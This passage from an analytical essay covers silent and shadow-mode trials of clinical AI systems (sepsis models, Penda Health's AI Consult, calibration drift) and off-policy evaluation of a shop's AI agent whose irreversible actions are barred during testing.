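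Calculating an AUC also requires reference answers, but researchers can take them from billing codes or from labels assigned for another purpose. Checking a system on site requires finding out what was actually wrong with the patient. If the billing codes are poor, a system that matches them 90% of the time may do much worse when compared with patients' actual conditions.

The review also found relatively little discussion of how staff and patients would deal with the systems. The Toronto team did more than most. They timed the tool, which gave an answer in under a minute, and surveyed families after their appointments. Of 44 respondents, 34 said they most wanted to know whether their child would need surgery, which is what the model predicts. About two-thirds supported using AI in their care. Some of the others worried that it would replace contact with their doctor. The families were giving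 opinions on a tool that nobody had yet used in their care, and a silent trial can't show whether seeing its outputs would make staff's decisions better or worse.

The studies differed so much in their methods, and even in what they called a silent trial, that it would be hard to use them to estimate how often a system that does well on past records fails on live ones. Another review, *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, also found that silent trials lack a standard method. Adelaide University reports that there are no formal guidelines for running them.

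McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, introduce Project CANAIRI (the Collaboration for Translational Artificial Intelligence Trials), an international consortium that will develop guidance for silent trials in healthcare. They want these trials to do more than measure accuracy. A hospital could also use one to choose the score at which a warning should sound, see whether the system fits into staff routines, check that it works equally well for different groups of local patients, and involve patients before the system affects their care. McCradden, who leads the project, would like hospitals eventually to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool.

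### Why accuracy is easiest to measure before anyone acts

Silent trials also avoid a problem that arises when staff respond to a system's warnings. If staff prevent the harm that a warning correctly predicted, the warning looks false. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors see a warning and give fluids and a steroid, the patient's blood pressure holds, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

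In an invented example, 80 of 1,000 patients would develop low blood pressure under usual care. The model flags 100 patients, including 60 of those 80. In a silent trial, researchers would find that 60% of the warnings were correct and that the model caught 75% of the cases. Now suppose staff see the warnings, treat all 100 patients and prevent 40 of the 60 cases.

| | Silent trial | Staff act on the warnings |
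|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who develop low blood pressure | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Unflagged patients who develop it | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Warnings that appear correct | 60% | 20% |
| Cases that the model appears to catch | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

The model is the same in both columns. It has halved the number of cases, but its measured performance looks much worse. Only the figure for unflagged patients stays the same, because their treatment didn't change.

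*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) measured this distortion in simulations where the model's true accuracy never changed. When the model raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the share of cases it appeared to catch was about 40% too low, in relative terms, and the share of warnings that appeared correct was about 65% too low. A hospital that trusted these figures might abandon a model that was saving lives.

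Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. In another example from Balcarcel and colleagues, a hospital offers a machine that oxygenates the blood only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates one patient's chance at 9%, so doctors withhold the machine and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prediction, and if the hospital retrains the model on such deaths, it may give the next similar patient a 0% chance. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can do harm even if it stays accurate after a hospital starts using it, and that a fall in accuracy may be a sign of benefit.

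Retraining after successful treatment causes the opposite mistake. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) explains that a sepsis model may prompt such good early treatment that the sickest patients do well. A model retrained on those patients may rate similar patients as low-risk.

A hospital that already uses a model can hide its outputs for a random group of patients, in effect running a small, continuous silent trial. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes hard to justify once staff rely on the model, since the patients in that group may get worse care. They propose estimating statistically what would have happened without the warnings. Their estimates were close to the true figures in simulations, but the method assumes that researchers have measured every factor that affects both the treatment and the outcome, which nobody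 can verify. A silent trial before launch avoids the problem more simply, because staff don't see the warnings and so can't react to them.

The shop would lose this advantage in a reversible trial. Suppose the agent decides that an account belongs to a fraudster. In shadow mode the account stays open unless staff have their own doubts, and a stolen card may later prove the agent right. In a reversible trial the agent closes the account, which prevents any fraud there, so the owner may never learn whether the agent was right. Reopening the account restores the customer's access but doesn't recover the evidence from the days it was closed.

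### Clinicians' suspicions in the record

Patients in a silent trial still receive usual care, which affects their outcomes. If doctors notice the danger the model predicted and prevent it themselves, a correct silent warning looks false. The researchers hide the predictions from the doctors, but the doctors' actions still enter the model's data.

Epic, which supplies electronic patient records, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's scores for 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, but 0.62 for those made before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

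However, doctors often suspect sepsis before a patient meets the criteria. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, they had already ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood test for lactate. When Kamran and colleagues counted only predictions made before the first of these orders, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss. Early predictions are also based on less data, which may explain part of the fall. Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally, clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis", according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). When a doctor orders a blood culture because a patient looks ill, the order enters the patient's record, and the model's score may then rise without giving the doctor any new information.

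The Michigan hospital was using the scores for live alerts, so this wasn't a silent trial. But a silent trial would have had the same fault, because comparing the model's hidden scores with later diagnoses would still have given it credit for the doctors' suspicions.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the first sign that clinicians suspected it. So the new version usually scored patients with sepsis higher than those without it, even before clinicians had shown any suspicion.

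That study also shows how a live model can affect the measured accuracy of a silent one. The second version's alerts were live, while the first version ran silently and scored lower at every site. Staff who acted on a live alert could have prevented some cases of sepsis, making correct predictions from either version look wrong. They could also have made an alert look correct. The study's definition of sepsis required signs of organ failure, a culture and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt doctors to order both the culture and the antibiotics. The overall rate of sepsis stayed close to its historical level at all four sites, so there is no sign of a large effect in either direction, though smaller effects could have cancelled out.

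Staff could leave the same kind of trace in the shop's records. If they mark a deletion request "identity checked, OK to erase" before acting on it, and the agent reads the request afterwards, its proposals will match their decisions almost perfectly, even if it can't tell a genuine request from one sent by a stranger. Nobody will add the mark once the agent handles requests alone. The owner can avoid this problem by applying the Michigan team's rule and counting only the proposals the agent makes before any staff member has touched the request.

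## Errors that appeared once clinicians used the outputs

After a satisfactory silent trial, a hospital will usually let staff see the system's outputs. New errors can then come from three sources. Clinicians may act on bad advice or ignore good advice. The hospital's daily work may change the data the system receives, for example when a nurse records a blood pressure two hours late. The system may also influence what clinicians do, which changes the notes, treatments and outcomes it later processes. A silent trial can't show errors that depend on staff seeing the outputs, but a longer or better one could catch some of the others.

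There is little evidence on how common each kind of error is. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 25 reviews and found little mature evidence from systems in routine care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, by an overlapping team, included only 18 studies, and only a few of those monitored a system in live use. Some of the most detailed figures come from a network of clinics in Kenya.

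### Advice that clinicians took and advice they ignored

Penda Health runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda added a tool, AI Consult, to its electronic records. When a clinician pressed a button, a language model commented on the patient's notes. The clinician still made every decision.

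*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 of these consultations from July to September 2024. A panel of physicians judged that 115 of the tool's responses, or 7.8%, contained potentially harmful advice. Clinicians adopted that advice fully in 25 cases and partly in 42, or 58% altogether. They adopted beneficial advice less often, using it to reduce a risk in their own notes in 118 cases, which the study reports as 22% of the cases in which the tool gave such advice.

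The 22% seems to include some risky notes for which the tool had offered nothing useful. Without them, the figure is 118 out of 480, or about 25%, which is still far below 58%. A bigger weakness in the comparison is that most of the responses with major safety concerns, when the team reviewed them again, were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician who then prescribed that treatment would count as following harmful advice, though they might have prescribed it anyway. To benefit from good advice, clinicians had to change their plans, and in 62% of consultations they changed nothing. The gap may therefore exist more because clinicians tended to keep their plans than because bad advice was especially persuasive. The study also had no control group, and clinicians chose when to press the button. Follow-up reviews found no patients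 injured by the harmful advice.

In a silent trial, physicians could have identified the 115 harmful responses from the notes and the tool's responses alone, but they couldn't have learned how many would make it into a patient's treatment. Of the 115 responses, 67 affected the final notes. The number would have been about 25 if clinicians had accepted harmful advice as rarely as they accepted helpful advice.

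Penda introduced a second version in January 2025. It ran automatically whenever a clinician finished an important part of the record, and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert popped up, and the clinician had to acknowledge it before continuing. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to receive this version. For the other half, the tool ran in shadow mode, so over nearly 40,000 visits the researchers could see which alerts that group would have received.

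In the first weeks, 35–40% of visits in both groups ended with at least one problem still red, so clinicians who could see the alerts resolved few more problems than clinicians who couldn't. Penda reviewed the alerts itself and judged them generally good. It fixed some faults in the tool, asked respected colleagues to promote it, coached individual clinicians, and sent each clinician their own figures and their rank among their peers. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who couldn't.

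Outside physicians rated a sample of the visits from written notes, without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the first month, clinicians with the tool made 4.3% fewer treatment errors than those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Over the next seven weeks, they made 12.7% fewer treatment errors and 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Penda had changed both the tool and the staff's habits by then, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error. OpenAI, which supplied the model, also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

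A longer silent trial would not have predicted any of this, because the shadow group's 40% would have been the same whether clinicians later heeded or ignored the alerts.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of the second version, run by the research group that had examined the first. The trial covered 103 clinical officers and about 9,700 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinician didn't. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but this result was compatible with no effect. The researchers had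 planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, so it could easily have missed a small benefit.

The trial also shows that clinicians may not follow good advice. A panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs that came with a red alert, and rated 918 mostly or definitely safe and appropriate and only 42 unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, and the panel thought their response was clinically justified in only 284. Unlike the 2025 rollout, the trial gave clinicians no extra incentive to use the tool. A silent trial of the same outputs would have shown that more than 90% of the advice was sound, which would seem to support a launch.

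### Sepsis alerts

A sepsis alert is useful only if someone responds quickly. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, a systematic review, finds that studies are inconsistent about who should receive an alert and what that person should do next. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises a study of how clinicians responded to alerts from one system, TREWS. In that study, 6,877 patients at five hospitals met the criteria for sepsis, and adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. However, the study did not randomly assign clinicians to confirm quickly or slowly, and they may have been quicker with patients whose sepsis was easier to recognise and treat.

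A silent trial can measure how many false alerts clinicians will have to deal with, though not how fast they will confirm an alert. Researchers often miss these false alerts because of how they count. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version of Epic's sepsis model in two ways, using 31,951 hospital stays. The usual method, which takes the highest score each patient received before sepsis began, gave an AUC of 0.86, and 14.5% of warnings were correct. Counting every prediction separately gave an AUC of 0.62, and only 4% of warnings were correct.

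Ward staff get the predictions one at a time, so the lower figures are closer to what they experience. If 24 warnings in 25 are false, some staff will probably start to ignore them. The hospital could have discovered the false alarms before launch by analysing the silent trial differently, but it could learn how long nurses would put up with them only by switching the alerts on.

### Faster work and closer agreement

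It is harder to notice when people accept outputs too readily, because the work goes smoothly. After their silent trial of a system that finds side effects of immunotherapy, Gallifant and colleagues ran a randomized study of its users. Seventeen research staff labelled side effects in doctors' notes with and without the system's suggestions. With the suggestions, the median time per note fell by 43.5%, from 428 seconds to 242.

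Agreement between the reviewers rose sharply, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For the severity of current side effects, alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.85 on one set of notes and from 0.51 to 0.82 on the other. Accuracy improved much less. The share of severity labels that matched the reference answers rose from 80.0% to 84.3%, which could be due to chance. Reviewers got all six current severity labels right for 25.9% of notes with the system and 19.4% without it, a barely statistically significant difference. They did clearly better at recording whether the doctor blamed the drug, with accuracy rising from 86.4% to 92.8%.

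If the system labels 100 side effects and gets 16 wrong, two reviewers who accept every suggestion will agree on all 100 and make the same 16 mistakes. Two reviewers who work alone and make 16 mistakes each will disagree about many of them, so a supervisor can see which labels to check. Suggestions can remove these disagreements even while making each reviewer slightly more accurate.

The system highlighted the phrases behind each suggestion, so the reviewers may also have agreed because they checked the same evidence and reached the same correct conclusion. Gallifant and colleagues say that their design couldn't distinguish better consistency from complacency. Researchers could tell the two apart by planting wrong suggestions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

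Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output, has probably also occurred in live care. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* cites one probable event, which Rohren and colleagues reported in 2025. One event is too few to estimate how often this bias occurs.

Running the system silently could not have revealed how the 17 reviewers used its suggestions. Seeing the suggestions was enough to change their behaviour, and the study didn't affect any patient's treatment. A hospital can therefore learn something about how its staff react before the outputs affect patients. Their reactions may differ in a busy clinic, where reviewers have more reason to be careful and less time.

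### Data that arrived late or not at all

During the first month of the 2025 rollout, Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that AI Consult was often too slow to be useful, because its response time rose sharply with the number of simultaneous requests. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to below three seconds. Some clinicians also wrote up their notes late, so the patient might already have collected the drugs by the time AI Consult could comment on the prescription. Penda had to persuade these clinicians to write their notes as they went along.

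A better silent trial could have caught both problems without anyone seeing an alert. It would have had to run in every clinic at full load, record how long each response took, and compare the time of each note with the time the pharmacy handed over the drugs.

Other timing problems were social. Before the rollout, Penda had tried running the check when a clinician sent the patient to the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then clinicians had usually explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable taking it back. Early users also waited in case an alert was coming, until Penda added a green tick to show there was no problem. Penda found these faults by letting clinicians try the tool, and a log of outputs hidden from clinicians would not have shown them.

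*Machine learning on asynchronous clinical pages to predict clinical deterioration* explains that hospital staff often record vital signs and laboratory results late or inconsistently. It cites this as one reason the usual early-warning scores often detect fewer than a quarter of the events they should predict.

*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) measured how such problems develop over time. It followed four AI systems at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, using records of 68,000 to 1.24 million predictions per system. Nobody retrained the models or changed their thresholds during that time. Kopanitsa compared each system's performance on validation data from before launch with its performance in the first six months of use and afterwards.

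The main measure was calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the event, and its calibration slope is 1. A slope below 1 means the model's predictions are too extreme, with high risks too high relative to low ones. The table also gives the AUC, which depends only on how well the model ranks patients.

| System | Calibration slope: validation, first six months, later | AUC: validation, later | Link with missing inputs | Link with late inputs |
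|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, deterioration on wards | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 0.82, 0.78 | −0.42 | −0.35 |
| B, sepsis | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 0.80, 0.75 | −0.38 | −0.27 |
| C, diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 0.84, 0.82 | −0.24 | −0.08 |
| D, 30-day outcomes from scans | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.79 | −0.21 | −0.23 |

All four slopes fell. Kopanitsa also reports an intercept for each system, which shows whether its predictions are too high or too low overall. System B's intercept fell from 0.01 to −0.41. If the later slope and intercept describe a single fitted line, patients with a predicted sepsis risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 63%, and those with a predicted risk of 2% had an actual risk of about 4%. A hospital that watched only the AUC would have noticed little for the first six months, when system B's AUC went from 0.80 to 0.79.

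The last two columns show how strongly the slope was associated with problems in the data. For system A, when the share of missing inputs was one standard deviation above its average, the slope tended to be 0.42 standard deviations lower. In these columns, only the association between late inputs and system C's slope could plausibly be due to chance. The associations with changes in patient demographics were only −0.03 to −0.06, and all of them could be due to chance. In systems A and B, the inputs that increasingly went missing included recent vital signs, laboratory results that weren't ready yet, and forms that staff hadn't completed.

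These are correlations in four anonymous systems at one organisation. Missing data and poor calibration might both have another cause, such as a ward reorganisation. The evidence is stronger because the data problems tended to appear before or alongside the loss of calibration, and because the result held when Kopanitsa left out each system in turn.

Kopanitsa compared validation with live use and excluded systems that had run only silently, so the study doesn't show that a silent trial would have missed the drift. If the cause was ordinary hospital work, a silent model would have received the same late and incomplete data, and its calibration should have slipped too. The length of the trial would have mattered, because the slope fell gradually, by an average of 0.08 in the first three months and 0.14 in the first nine across the four systems. A six-month trial of system A, the longest that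 Article 60 of the AI Act allows without an extension, would have ended with a slope of about 0.88, well before it reached 0.71. Similarly, Wong and colleagues' encouraging results for Epic's second sepsis model came from data collected immediately after each site introduced it, so they can't show how the model would perform a year later.

Eye screening in Thailand is an older, well-known example of dependence on local conditions. Google tested an AI system there for diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina caused by diabetes, and in 2020 Emma Beede and colleagues described its use in clinics. Kopanitsa lists the signals that a monitor of the Thai screening programme could watch: whether the photographs are good enough to grade, how long the queues are, how much operators and sites differ, and whether data go missing. A silent trial on the clinics' own photographs would show how many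 the system couldn't grade, but not what a nurse does when the system rejects a photograph and the patient is waiting.

### When the system changes later cases

AI Consult affected clinicians even before it gave an alert. Korom and colleagues recorded the share of visits in which the tool's first response on any part was red. Among clinicians with access, this share fell from 45% to 35% over the study, while in the shadow group it stayed between 45% and 50%. The clinicians with access appear to have learned what triggered red responses and avoided it.

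This fall may be good for patients, but some of it may only reflect better record-keeping, since a missing vital sign was enough to trigger a red alert. Korom and colleagues found a similar fall in treatment alone, which suggests that clinicians were changing more than their records. Either way, the notes the tool received were now different from the ones Penda had tested it on. If clinicians stop making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones will be harder to detect, and a tool that did well on the old notes might do worse on the new ones.

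Penda could see the change only because it ran the tool live and in shadow mode at the same time. The change appeared in the live group but not in the shadow group, so the researchers could rule out that all clinicians were improving.

Staff's reactions may also explain some of the drift that Kopanitsa measured. The slope fell most for systems A and B, the ones that prompted staff to act. System A listed patients for ward teams to review, and system B sent live alerts. If staff prevented some of the predicted events, the slope would fall even if the model had not got worse. Kopanitsa acknowledges this kind of distortion. But both systems also depended heavily on fast-changing ward data, so late and missing inputs would produce the same pattern. The study can't separate the two explanations, though running a silent copy of each model at a similar hospital without alerts might have done so.

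Even a silent trial can influence care. The Toronto kidney model was still running silently when Rickard, a clinician there, noticed that she could predict its results. Over three years, she cut the share of children with swollen kidneys whom she sent for invasive nuclear scans from 80% to 58%, according to *Exposure to AI models may improve clinical efficiency and care*, an article from SickKids, the hospital that built the model. The research team calls this "induced belief revision" and attributes it to collecting and labelling data for the model.

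The case involves one clinician and no comparison group. The hospital says Rickard made no other changes to her practice, but experience alone could have changed her judgement in three years. If the explanation is right, a hospital can't assume that a trial is silent just because nobody treating the patients sees the outputs. It also has to keep the people who label the data away from the patients in the trial, which may be impossible in a small specialist clinic. The shop has the same problem if the staff who grade the agent's hidden proposals also handle the customers' requests.

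### From silent trials to reversible trials

The hospital cases suggest an argument that reversible trials have a similar blind spot:

1. In a silent trial nobody acts on the outputs, so the trial withholds their consequences.
2. Some errors appear only when outputs have consequences.
3. A silent trial can therefore miss those errors.
4. A reversible trial also withholds some consequences, namely those that nobody can undo.
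5. A reversible trial can therefore miss errors in the same way.

Premise 1 is true almost by definition, although the Toronto clinician's experience suggests that hidden outputs can still have some influence. The Penda studies support premise 2, because clinicians' responses to the alerts varied so much with coaching and incentives that nobody could have predicted them from the hidden outputs. Kopanitsa's results support premise 2 only weakly, since a long silent trial might have shown the same drift. Step 3 follows from premises 1 and 2.

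The difficulty is in the inference from premise 4 to step 5. Most of the errors in the hospital cases appeared because people saw the outputs and acted on them. A reversible trial also lets people do this. When the shop's agent issues a refund, the customer gets the money and may write back, and staff who check the log can react too. Concluding from the hospital evidence that a reversible trial hides people's reactions overlooks the main difference between the two designs.

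Customers might discover that the agent refunds any order they describe as "damaged", and tell others. This would not happen in shadow mode, because staff would still decide every refund. In a reversible trial, the owner would see damage claims rise. To check that the agent was the cause rather than a careless courier, the owner could copy Penda's design, letting the agent handle half of the customers and running it in shadow mode for the rest.

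Staff may also change their behaviour. A supervisor who has read 500 correct refunds in the log may only skim the next 500. A reversible trial can expose this if someone else rechecks a sample and the trial lasts long enough. At Penda, there was almost no effect on unresolved alerts in the first month but a large one in later weeks. A one-month trial at the shop might likewise cover only the period when staff are most attentive, or end before they have worked out how to use the log.

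Step 5 does hold for errors that depend on a permanent consequence. A reversible trial can't reveal these errors, just as a silent trial in a hospital can't. With the deletion tool off, no customer permanently loses data, so the owner can't observe the complaint, the attempted repair or the effect on the customer's next order. The trial also produces no data on how the agent uses the tool, which is a problem of statistical coverage.

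However, the hospital studies don't show how common or serious such errors are, because none of them compared reversible with irreversible actions. The live phases weren't reversible trials either, since a Penda patient can't undo taking an unnecessary antibiotic. Clinicians protected patients by deciding whether to act on the advice, as staff would in a shop with an approval gate. The evidence from Penda therefore applies most directly to a shop where the agent proposes deletions and staff are asked to approve them.

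Suppose 48 of the agent's 600 proposed deletions a year (8%) are wrong. If staff approve 58% of the wrong ones, as Penda's clinicians did with harmful advice, the shop will wrongly delete about 28 customers' data. If they approve 22%, it will delete about 11. Shop staff aren't Kenyan clinicians, so neither rate is a forecast for them. But the owner could learn only about the 48 wrong proposals from a silent trial. A reversible trial with a gate on refunds would show how often staff approve bad refunds. That is some guide to how often they would approve bad deletions, provided they take about the same care over both.

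### What each trial leaves hidden

The shop's owner can learn different things from shadow mode and from a reversible trial with the deletion tool off.

| What the owner wants to know | Shadow mode | Reversible trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent judges live requests correctly | Visible, if someone checks the staff's own decisions too | Partly hidden, because closing an account can prevent the fraud that would have proved the agent right |
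| What the agent does after a customer replies to it | Hidden | Visible |
| How staff and customers react to the agent | Hidden | Visible for answers, refunds and closures |
| Whether the agent changes later requests | Hidden | Visible, given enough time and a comparison group |
| Which data the agent would delete | Visible as a proposal | Hidden |
| What follows from a permanent deletion | Hidden | Hidden |

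The owner could run both trials together. The agent would answer customers, issue refunds and close accounts, but would only record what it would have done with the deletions. This would fill every row of the table except the last, though the entries for deletions would be proposals rather than actions.

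## What trial records cannot show about actions never taken

An owner who runs both trials together for a month will have a log of 9,950 completed requests and 50 proposed deletions, and will want to use it to forecast how the agent will perform when the deletion tool is turned on.

Statisticians call this kind of forecast off-policy evaluation. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may be partly random. The logging policy, which produced the records, is the agent with the deletion tool turned off. The target policy, whose value the owner wants to know, is the agent with the tool turned on.

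### Reweighting the log

Such forecasts often work well. Suppose that when a parcel arrives damaged, the agent picks at random between a refund, which it offers 20% of the time, and a replacement, which it offers 80% of the time. Refunds satisfy 90% of customers and replacements satisfy 70%, so 74% are satisfied overall. The owner wonders what would happen if the agent offered refunds 60% of the time. The log can answer this without another trial, because the owner can count each refund in it more heavily and each replacement less. The formula is

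estimated value = (1/n) × Σ [π(a|x) / π₀(a|x)] × r.

Here n is the number of records, x is the situation, a is the agent's action, and r is the result, which is 1 if the customer was satisfied and 0 otherwise. The probability of the action is π under the target policy and π₀ under the logging policy. The importance weight π/π₀ is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for a refund and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for a replacement. In 1,000 complaints, 180 customers were satisfied with a refund and 560 with a replacement, so the estimate is (3 × 180 + 0.5 × 560)/1,000, or 82%.

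If the agent had offered refunds only 1% of the time, each refund would have a weight of 60, and about ten customers would determine most of the estimate. The estimate would still be right on average, and a longer trial would make it more reliable. But if the agent had never offered refunds, the weight would be 0.6/0, which is undefined, and a longer trial would only add more replacements to the log.

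The formula therefore requires coverage, which means the logging policy must give some probability to every action that the target policy might take, in each situation where it might take it. If the owner caps refunds at €100 during the trial, 800 small refunds don't cover a refund of €400, even though both use the same tool.

A computer running the formula may not report an error when coverage fails. A barred action never appears in the log, so the program never divides by zero and leaves the action out. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, proved that the resulting error in the estimate equals the average result of the missing actions, weighted by how often the target policy would take them. The formula counts every deletion as zero, which means a failure if the owner is adding up successes and no loss if the owner is adding up losses.

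Sachdeva and colleagues give an example in which results range from −1 to 0. A good policy averages −0.1 and a bad one −0.7. Suppose the bad policy takes untried actions 60% of the time and each scores −1. These actions lower its average by 0.6, but the formula leaves them out and scores the policy at −0.1, the same as the good one. A program that chooses between the two by this score may pick the bad one, even with unlimited data.

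In a task with several steps, the weight is the product of the ratios at each step. If every ratio were 1.2, the weight after 50 steps would be about 9,100, so a few long conversations could dominate the estimate. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that evaluating a policy requires coverage only along the path that policy would follow, so the owner doesn't need records of everything an agent could do. But one barred step removes coverage for everything after it, including steps that staff could easily reverse. With the deletion tool off, for example, the log has no record of how the agent would answer a customer who writes back asking for an old invoice it has just erased.

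### Worst-case bounds

Deletions are only 0.5% of the shop's requests. Suppose the owner also wants the agent to pay suppliers by bank transfers that nobody can recall, so that 8% of its decisions in full use would be irreversible. The trial bars all of these, and the agent succeeds at 99% of the rest. If s is its unknown success rate on the barred decisions, its overall success rate will be

0.92 × 0.99 + 0.08 × s.

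The log contains no information about s, which could be anything from 0 to 1. Overall success therefore lies somewhere between 91.08% and 99.08%.

That range may look tolerable, but it counts every failure equally. Let a reversible failure cost 1 unit and an irreversible one 200. The expected cost per decision is then

0.92 × 0.01 × 1 + 0.08 × (1 − s) × 200,

which lies between 0.0092 and 16.0092. If a unit is €5 of staff time, 10,000 decisions will cost the shop somewhere between €460 and €800,460.

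These are worst-case bounds of a kind that the economist Charles Manski introduced in 1990. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) applies the idea to off-policy evaluation. The method estimates the part of the target policy's value that the records cover and replaces the rest with its lowest and highest possible values. More records narrow a confidence interval but not the distance between these bounds, which is 8% of 200, or 16, whether the trial lasts one month or ten.

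Few people would expect the agent to fail at every irreversible decision, but the reasons to doubt such a result come from outside the log. An owner who wants a narrower range of possible failure rates has to turn those reasons into an assumption.

| Assumption about the barred decisions | Overall success | Expected cost per decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.08% to 99.08% | 0.0092 to 16.0092 |
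| The agent fails at no more than half | 95.08% to 99.08% | 0.0092 to 8.0092 |
| It fails at no more than 10% | 98.28% to 99.08% | 0.0092 to 1.6092 |
| It fails no more often than at the others | 99.00% to 99.08% | 0.0092 to 0.1692 |
| It fails exactly as often as at the others | 99.00% | 0.1692 |

An owner who expects the trial's 99% to hold in full use is making the assumption in the last row, perhaps without noticing. Even under that assumption, the expected cost per decision is about 17 times what it was in the trial. The assumption in the second-to-last row is reasonable if the agent takes more care over permanent actions and if those actions don't require knowledge that the other jobs never tested, such as which invoices the tax authorities want the shop to keep.

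Khan and colleagues mainly study a different assumption, that the average result changes only gradually from one situation to the next. Suppose that under the €100 cap the agent got 2% of its largest refunds wrong. If the error rate changes by at most one percentage point for every extra €100, the rate for €300 refunds lies between 0% and 4%. In two tests on partly synthetic data, assuming gradual change gave narrower bounds than were possible without it. Records from below the cap can't confirm that the error rate changes this slowly above it, so Khan and colleagues suggest varying the assumed maximum change to see how much the conclusion depends on it.

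The method starts from records of the same action in other situations. It could help with large refunds, but the trial barred deletions in every situation. To apply the method to deletions, the owner would have to assume that deleting data resembles some other action, such as closing an account, and decide how closely.

### Other data and other questions

The shop has records of deletions because staff carried out all 50 requests. Suppose that in 46 of them the agent proposed erasing exactly the data that staff erased. The owner can find out how those deletions turned out. If the agent would have carried out its own proposals correctly, only four deletions in 10,000 requests remain for which the owner can't tell what the agent's action would have led to. At 200 units each, those four can add at most 0.08 units per request to the expected cost, compared with 1 unit for all 50.

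Those four proposals may be the important ones. If the agent would erase invoices that staff always keep, that action has zero probability in the staff's records, so the records cannot show what would happen after it. Someone could read the four proposals and judge them wrong, which would be useful, but they would be predicting the consequences rather than observing them.

The owner can also evaluate a different policy, chosen so that the existing records cover it. *DOLCE* (2025) describes methods that do this. At the shop, this could be the agent with its deletion tool permanently off. The trial can give a good estimate of that policy's value, but the owner wanted to know the value of the agent with the tool available.

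Sachdeva and colleagues compared three remedies for programs that learn from logs: barring untried actions, filling in guessed results for them, and limiting how often the new policy may take them. The limit was particularly effective in their experiments, and it would also help the shop's owner. If irreversible decisions were capped at 0.1% of the total, they could add at most 0.2 per decision to the expected cost, instead of 16. Guessing the results is riskier. If the owner assumes a failure rate of 1% for the 8% of decisions that are irreversible and the true rate is 10%, the cost forecast will be too low by 0.08 × 0.09 × 200, or 1.44 per decision.

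### How often agents act irreversibly

The 8% is invented, and the real share seems to be lower for most agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from companies that build on its Claude models. About 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in about 73% of the calls, a figure Anthropic considers an upper limit.

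Claude assigned these labels, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the records by hand. The researchers also couldn't reliably tell real work from tests. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and an agent that edits a file 200 times adds 200 calls to the total. We can therefore learn little about the shop from the average. If emails to customers count as irreversible, so do most of the shop's answers, as they did under Waghmare and Sufi's classes.

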